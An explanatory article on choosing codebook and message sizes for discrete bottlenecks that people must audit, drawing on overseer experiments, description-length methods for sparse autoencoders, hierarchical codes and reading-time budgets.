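Being able to predict the model didn't lead to better decisions. People followed the visible two-feature model no more closely than the hidden eight-feature one, even though in the first experiment they said they were slightly more confident in the visible one. On ordinary apartments, they would have done better on average by accepting the model's price.

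### Finding the model's mistakes

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also included apartments for which the model's price was badly wrong, including one with a single bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added \$350,000 per bathroom and did not account for the odd combination, so its price was far too high. A good overseer would notice this and choose a much lower price.

In the first two experiments, people who saw the calculation corrected this mistake less than people who didn't. Cutting the explanation from eight features to two had no strong effect on how much they corrected it.

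The display that made the model easiest to predict was also among those that made people less likely to correct it. The researchers suggest two reasons. The visible numbers may have distracted people from what was unusual about the apartment. People had also just guessed what price the model would predict, and those who guessed well may have become attached to a figure that was too high.

The third experiment, with 1,000 people, supports the idea that task order matters. Participants priced every apartment themselves before they saw any model, and showing the calculation no longer made them worse at correcting the mistake. In the fourth, 800 people saw a two-feature model without having to guess its predictions. Again, those who saw the calculation corrected the mistake less, so attachment to an earlier guess can't be the whole explanation. When the display warned that the apartment had an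 unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, people corrected more and the calculation no longer made a clear difference.

The paper calls the problem information overload, but that seems a strong term for a calculation with two features, and distraction may describe it better. Either way, shortening the message isn't enough if it still draws attention away from the case itself. A code that accurately reports what the model used will leave out what the model ignored, such as the odd ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms.

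People who had any model also priced another unusual apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, less accurately than people who had none. On ordinary apartments, the model helped. An average over all cases would hide this difference, and organisations often employ an overseer for the unusual cases.

Lage and colleagues tested a narrower kind of fault-finding by asking people whether a recommendation followed from the rules. Longer rules and more new terms didn't clearly reduce accuracy, so with enough time people can notice when a system departs from its stated reasoning. But the rules were correct by definition, so nobody had to notice a bad rule, such as a wrong price for a bathroom.

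An overseer may also have to check whether the codes correctly describe the input. Ramaswamy and colleagues' recognition task is close to such a check. People shown 8 concepts missed 28% of those present in the image, and people shown 32 missed 43%. Someone who fails to see a concept can't reliably confirm that the model was right to mark it as present, so false codes may be harder to catch in a larger display, even when predictions hold steady. The experiment didn't test this directly, because it used only images for which the explanation, with correctly marked concepts, agreed with the model.

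## How to choose a size that people can audit

Nobody appears to have tested a complete method for sizing a discrete bottleneck that people will audit. But a designer can combine tests that researchers have so far used separately:

1. Decide who will read the codes and what question they have to answer.
2. Estimate how many bits the task needs.
3. Train models with different codebook sizes and message lengths, changing one at a time.
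4. Record how much of its capacity each model uses.
5. Check for side paths.
6. Test whether people who haven't seen the inputs can use the codes, both common and rare.
7. Swap codes and check whether the output changes as those readers expect.
8. Choose the smallest design that passes both a performance threshold and a legibility threshold.

### The reader, the question and the thresholds

The choice of reader affects how many codes a bottleneck can have, because a chemist may recognise a code for hydroxyl groups from a few examples, while most people would not. The codes must also preserve the distinctions the reader needs to answer a particular question, and researchers must be able to check the answer. "Is this system safe?" is too vague, but if the question is "Will it reject this loan application?", researchers can compare the reader's prediction with what the system does.

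The designer should set both thresholds at this stage, because anyone who sets them after seeing the results can pick figures that a favourite design already meets. For example, the thresholds might require accuracy within two points of the unrestricted model's and correct predictions from readers in 85% of cases.

### Estimating the bits and running the sweep

If a task has a fixed list of equally likely answers, the minimum capacity it needs, in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of the number of answers. For other tasks, the capacity has to be measured. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) did this for DINOv3, a vision model, in *Structuring Sparsity*. They rounded the model's internal vectors more and more coarsely and fed the results to a simple predictor they had already trained. Performance on classifying images and labelling their parts hardly dropped as long as the rounded vectors kept about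 80% of the original variation. Depth estimation needed about 90% to retain 95% of its accuracy.

From this, the designer knows how much error is tolerable before training any codebook, and can then train a few trial codebooks to estimate how many bits keep the error that low. This estimate of the bits needed may be too high, because a network trained with a bottleneck can learn to discard details the task doesn't need.

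The sweep should vary codebook size $K$ and message length $n$ separately because they place different demands on the reader and can affect task performance differently. In Discrete Latent Reasoning, message length had a clearer effect on accuracy than codebook size.

Reports should give each model's used capacity alongside its nominal capacity. *Lost and Found in Translation* (2026) reports both the number of active codes and their entropy as a share of the maximum. On a set of handwritten digits, all ten codes were active, but the entropy of the encoder's codes was 91% of the maximum, equivalent to about eight equally common codes.

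Zhang and colleagues ran a sweep of this kind for AtomDisc, their codebook for atoms in molecules. They compared codes with functional groups, the small arrangements of atoms that chemists use to classify molecules. The counts in the table are calculated from the percentages they reported.

| Codebook size | Codes in use | Codes covering several groups | Information about the group |
|---|---|---|---|
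| 256 | 242 | 91 (38%) | 0.530 |
| 512 | 467 | 146 (31%) | 0.582 |
| 1,024 | 886 | 223 (25%) | 0.608 |

They chose 512 codes because that size captured most of the available information, left few codes unused and took fewer resources to train with than 1,024. They also point out that the average information per code fell as the codebook grew, which they call fragmentation. But the average had to fall even if every new code marked a useful distinction, because the contributions of the individual codes add up to the total, which rose by 15% while the number of codes in use nearly quadrupled.

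The number of ambiguous codes matters more to a reader than their share. The share fell as the codebook grew, but the number more than doubled, so someone learning the largest codebook would have more ambiguous entries to remember. Some of these may reflect real similarities. Code 20, for example, covers carbon atoms in both aromatic rings and alkenes.

### A budget in hours

Suppose the task needs 60 bits per message. Ten codes from a codebook of 64 provide this, since each carries 6 bits. So do six codes from a codebook of 1,024, or five from a codebook of 4,096. If a person takes two minutes to study examples of a code and label it, labelling the whole codebook takes about 2 hours for 64 codes, 34 hours for 1,024 and 137 hours for 4,096.

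The total time also depends on how many messages the person will read:

$$T = cK + Mrn$$

Here $c$ is the time to label a code, $M$ is the number of messages, and $r$ is the time to read one code in a message. The table assumes $r$ is three seconds.

| Messages to read | 10 codes from 64 | 6 codes from 1,024 | 5 codes from 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 hours | 39 hours | 141 hours |
| 10,000 | 85 hours | 84 hours | 178 hours |
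| 100,000 | 835 hours | 534 hours | 553 hours |
| 1,000,000 | 8,335 hours | 5,034 hours | 4,303 hours |

The smallest codebook is best for a short audit. The codebook of 1,024 becomes better at 9,600 messages, and the codebook of 4,096 becomes the best of the three only after about 123,000. Sizes in between can be better still. For example, auditing 10,000 messages of eight codes each from a codebook of 256 would take 75 hours, and each message would provide 64 bits.

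These break-even points apply to one trained model. Because retraining can change the codes' meanings, $M$ should count only the messages between one retraining and the next. The best codebook size is therefore smaller for a system that developers retrain every month than for one they leave unchanged for years.

Assuming three seconds per code favours large codebooks, because a reader can memorise 64 codes but would have to look up most of 4,096. In Lage and colleagues' experiment, looking up definitions slowed people down. If codes from the 1,024-entry codebook take five seconds each, reading six of them takes as long as reading ten memorised codes at three seconds each, so the larger codebook saves no reading time to offset the time spent labelling it.

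The budget also assumes that a code has the same meaning in every position. If each position needs its own dictionary, labelling takes 21, 205 or 683 hours.

### Testing the codes and choosing a size

Researchers can check for side paths around the bottleneck without human readers, for example by cutting off the other routes to the output, as Debot and Marra did. They should do this before paying people to interpret the codes, because the model may barely use them.

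Another easy check is whether similar inputs share codes. Garg and colleagues found that sentences with the same label shared 2.1 to 7.6 times as many codes as sentences with similar vocabulary but different labels. This consistency makes a codebook more likely to be readable, but it doesn't show that a person can read the codes.

As with reasoning codes, the blind test compares predictions made with and without the codes, but here it needs separate samples of common and rare codes. A code that appears in one message in 10,000 has only about a 2% chance of appearing in a random sample of 200, yet rare codes may mark the unusual inputs that an overseer most needs to understand. With 100 answers per design and a true success rate of 85%, the measured rate could be off by seven points, so a small difference between designs is weak evidence that one is better.

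The swap test checks the readers' labels and the model's use of the codes together, so readers should record their predictions before they see the result. It can also show whether codes that look like duplicates are interchangeable, which was not true of Zhang and colleagues' two hydroxyl codes.

Legibility may first rise and then fall as a codebook grows, so a codebook larger than one that passes may still fail. Among the designs that pass, the designer should choose the one with the lowest total reading time for the expected number of messages, which may not be the one with the lowest $K$. The designer should then retest the chosen design with new readers, because the best score among many candidates is partly luck. If no design passes both thresholds, the designer needs a different kind of bottleneck or a narrower audit question.

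### Choosing by the shortest description

Tests with readers are slow, so researchers have looked for ways to calculate a size instead. One is the minimum description length (MDL) principle, which is to choose the model that minimizes the total number of bits needed to describe the model and to transmit the data using it.

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, applied this to sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They imagine sending a network's activations to a friend. For each input, the sender transmits the active features and their strengths, $z$. The friend also needs the decoder, which turns the features back into activations. The description length is therefore

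$$DL = |z|_{\text{bits}} + |\mathrm{Dec}|_{\text{bits}}$$

The sender transmits the decoder only once, so its cost per input becomes negligible with enough data, and Ayonrinde and colleagues drop it. If $L_0$ features out of $D$ are active and each strength takes $B$ bits, the remaining cost is at most about

$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

Using fewer active features usually requires a larger dictionary to achieve the same error. Reducing the number of active features shortens the description, but enlarging the dictionary lengthens it, so the description is often shortest at an intermediate dictionary size.

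In the paper's example, an SAE for the language model GPT-2 takes 1,405 bits per token, with 65 of its 25,000 features active and 7 bits for the strength of each active feature. Sending all 768 of the model's original numbers takes 5,376 bits. The opposite extreme is a dictionary with one entry for every possible text of 128 tokens. The paper gives 13,993 bits for this dictionary, but its formula gives only about 2,006, because the published figure multiplies two terms that the formula adds. The SAE still has the shortest description, though by a smaller margin than the published figures show, and it is the only one of the three that loses information.

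The largest dictionary would have about $10^{602}$ entries, so it makes no sense to leave the dictionary out of the description length. The same problem arises on a smaller scale whenever people have to learn the dictionary. Reading time, $T = cK + Mrn$, has the same two parts as the description length, but is measured in hours. People have to account for the dictionary in many cases where a computer can ignore it.

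To choose an SAE, Ayonrinde and colleagues set a maximum error and train SAEs of different widths that meet it. They then round each SAE's feature strengths as coarsely as the maximum error allows, calculate the entropy of the rounded values, and select the SAE with the lowest total entropy.

The test used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and SAEs that all reached about the same error. SAEs with few, heavily used features learned small fragments of digits. Very wide SAEs learned features that looked like whole digits from the dataset. The shortest description came from an SAE in between, whose features looked like pen strokes that several digits could share. The result is intuitive, but the dataset is simple, and no independent readers rated the features.

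### How description length treats split concepts

Suppose features A and B are each present 10% of the time. An SAE can represent them with one feature each, or with three features for A alone, B alone, and both together. The three-feature version always has fewer active features on average, so ordinary SAE training favours it.

This split doesn't always reduce description length. If A and B occur independently, the two-feature version takes 0.938 bits per input and the three-feature version takes 0.954. If they occur together 8% of the time, the two-feature version still takes 0.938 bits, but the three-feature version takes only 0.685. MDL therefore discourages some splitting but not all of it. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which has the same first author, credits the method with solving the problem of undesired splitting. That claim seems too strong.

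Description length also favours hierarchies. Suppose 20% of inputs show an animal and 5% show a bird. With one feature for birds and another for other animals, the description takes 0.896 bits. It takes 0.884 bits if the sender first reports whether there is an animal and, if there is one, then reports whether it is a bird. The saving is small here, but the hierarchical description is never longer, and it keeps a code for the general concept.

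Fel and colleagues extended this approach in 2026. They still count the bits needed to describe the dictionary, spread over the tokens it is used for, and add the bits needed to describe whatever the features miss. They also group features into blocks that switch on together. With three features per block, choosing 10 blocks out of 1,000 takes about 78 bits, while choosing the same 30 features individually from 3,000 takes about 239.

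On DINOv3, blocks of two to four features gave the shortest descriptions. Blocks can also reduce fragmentation. In an older vision model, one block covered curves at every angle, which an SAE had split across separate features. But position within a block is continuous, so a reader has to understand a range of meanings instead of a single label.

### Why the shortest description may not be the clearest

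In a strictly discrete bottleneck, codes have no strengths, so $B = 0$ and the formula reduces to $n \log_2 K$, the nominal capacity. The three designs in the budget example all take 60 bits. If every code is equally common and the dictionary's description length is negligible, MDL scores them equally, although reading 1,000 messages takes 10 hours with one design and 141 hours with another.

The shortest description may also combine concepts that a reader would prefer to keep apart. If most red shapes are triangles, a single code for "red triangle" saves space, but it becomes misleading when the model also uses it for a red circle. A longer version of *Interpretability as Compression*, published as a post, acknowledges that compression alone doesn't guarantee interpretability. It also requires that people can understand each feature separately, which it calls independent additivity. The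 explanation of a whole message should be the sum of the explanations of its parts, as with "big", "blue", "bouncy" and "ball".

Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026) prove in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* that requiring clearer features can't improve the best available trade-off between the number of active features and the error. They also show, in a simplified model, that if every feature stands for exactly one concept, the average number of active features plus the average error equals the average number of concepts present, so removing one active feature adds one unit of error. Requiring clearer features can make the trade-off worse when concepts often occur together, because a feature that mixes those concepts can avoid this added error.

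The simplified model assumes that concepts point in perpendicular directions and are either present or absent, so it doesn't show how large the penalty is in real networks. It also counts active features instead of bits, but the calculation with A and B shows that combined features can also shorten the description, for the same reason.

A designer can use MDL to rule out some candidate dictionaries, especially very wide or very narrow ones, but readers still have to choose among the rest.

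### Small codebooks, alone or combined

The simplest design to audit is one small codebook with one code per input. The main objection is that a small codebook can merge different concepts into one code, as CIRF does with multiplication and division.

Combining several small choices gives far more capacity than making one. In *Adaptive Discrete Communication Bottlenecks with Dynamic Vector Quantization*, Liu, Lamb and colleagues (2022) cut each vector into segments and replace every segment with its nearest code. Four segments with 64 options each give almost 17 million possible messages. If each segment has its own meaning, a reader needs only 256 dictionary entries.

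Training doesn't ensure that each segment's meaning is independent of the others. If the meaning of each code depends on one other segment, people have to check 24,576 pairs of codes. Mentzer and colleagues' image codes, which also combine several small choices, showed no fixed visual meanings. A designer can test for independence by keeping one segment's code fixed, changing the others, and asking readers whether the fixed code's label still fits.

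### Hierarchical codes

With hierarchical codes, a reader can stop early for a rough description or continue for more detail. In residual quantization, the first code approximates the input, and each later code approximates the error that remains. For example, if the input is 7.3 and the first codebook contains 0, 5 and 10, the first code is 5, which leaves 2.3. If the second codebook contains −2, 0 and 2, the second code is 2, and the decoder adds 5 and 2 to get 7.

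If the first code were 10, the same second code would give 12. *HASTE* (2026) notes that a later code therefore has meaning only relative to the earlier ones, and that mistakes in the first codes do the most damage. With three levels of 64 codes, a reader needs 192 entries if the meanings are independent, but up to 266,304 if each meaning depends on all the codes before it. *PRQ-KMeans* (2026) finds that later levels can also repeat variation described by an earlier level instead of adding new detail.

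This dependence also complicates swap tests. *Steering intonational tunes in text-to-speech synthesis* (2026) compares two speech codecs, systems that turn speech into codes and back. In one, the later codes correct the errors of the first, so when the first code is swapped, they still correct the errors of the original. The other, Mimi, computes its first code separately from the rest, which makes the effect of a swap easier to interpret.

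Another kind of hierarchy uses nested dictionaries. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) train an SAE to reconstruct activations from its first features alone, from a larger set that includes them, and so on up to the full dictionary. Because the first features have to be useful without the rest, training pushes them toward representing general concepts.

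Bussmann and colleagues designed a nested SAE to prevent absorption, in which a specific feature replaces a general one on some inputs. They found absorption in ordinary SAEs for a model trained on children's stories. With 300 features, one responded to female words, including "Lily". With 1,000, the corresponding feature no longer responded to "Lily" because a separate feature did. In a simulation with known concepts, the nested SAE kept general features active alongside specific ones, whereas an ordinary SAE did not. Nesting slightly increased the reconstruction error in a larger language model.

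A hierarchy helps only if the general code describes the specific ones beneath it. Researchers often identify a "parent" feature by checking that it is active whenever its "child" is. Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, found that this check can pair unrelated concepts. One parent responded to words about time, such as "weekdays" and "morning", but its supposed child responded to "Republican" and "Democrat". The parent was weakly active on those words too, which was enough to pass the check. An overseer who read only the general level would think a text about political parties was about time.

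Cao and colleagues also require both features' vectors to point towards the child's concept. Their training method encourages this, and they report that it produces many more coherent pairs than earlier methods. Nesting doesn't guarantee the same features from one training run to the next, according to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), so a reader may still have to relearn the hierarchy after retraining.

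### Capacity that varies by input

Simple inputs need less description than complicated ones. Liu and colleagues therefore give the network a pool of bottlenecks with different numbers of segments, $G$, and codebook sizes, $L$. A small selection network picks one for each input, and a training penalty proportional to $G \ln L$ discourages unnecessary capacity.

At least one of the two adaptive versions beat a fixed codebook on seven of eight tasks that involved predicting what happens next in a game or simple scene. Many of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs, and on Ms. Pac-Man both adaptive versions scored less than half as well as the fixed one. In separate tests with cooperating agents, the fixed codebook had 4 bits, while the adaptive pool offered up to 32. The adaptive versions may therefore have succeeded there because they had more capacity rather than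 because they used it better.

The design creates two problems for a reader. The bottlenecks don't share codebooks, so a reader would have to learn 1,008 codes for a pool with all nine combinations of the sizes used in the agent tests. And across the eight prediction tasks, the model tended to use tighter bottlenecks where it performed worse, so an overseer would get the shortest messages on the tasks where the model most needs checking. Liu and colleagues suggest that hard tasks may need stronger limits to prevent overfitting, or that training had failed to find the right capacity.

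A single dictionary with a variable message length, as in AnyBottle, avoids the first problem but not the second, because a confidently wrong model would still send a short message.

### A large codebook labelled by a model

Labeling a codebook of 4,096 entries would take a person 137 hours, but a language model can write the labels instead. A model already does this in automated interpretability, one of the tests that Mack and colleagues used. The score in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) is the share of new examples for which the model correctly predicts, from its own label, whether the feature is active. The new examples need a reasonable mix of active and inactive cases, because always predicting "inactive" would be 99% accurate for a feature that is active 1% of the time.

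A high score may not mean that each feature has a single clear meaning. Mencattini and colleagues compared pairs of SAEs for Google's Gemma models in which one SAE had both fewer active features and lower error. Their theorem implies that this better-compressed SAE should tend to have more mixed features. For one type of SAE, the model-written labels indicated the opposite in 89% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. This suggests that the scores may be wrong but doesn't prove it, because the theorem applies to the best possible SAEs and the trained ones may fall short of that.

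The method also tests whether a label describes when a code is active, not what the code causes the model to do. Swap tests can partly check those effects. A person can also check a sample of the labels. If 60 randomly chosen labels are all correct, the true error rate is probably below 5%. This check takes two hours at two minutes per label. But 5% of 4,096 is about 205 wrong labels, and the sample may contain few of the codes that matter most to the audit. The person should also check every code linked to a serious outcome, such as refusing a loan, and any unfamiliar code that appears in a case under review.
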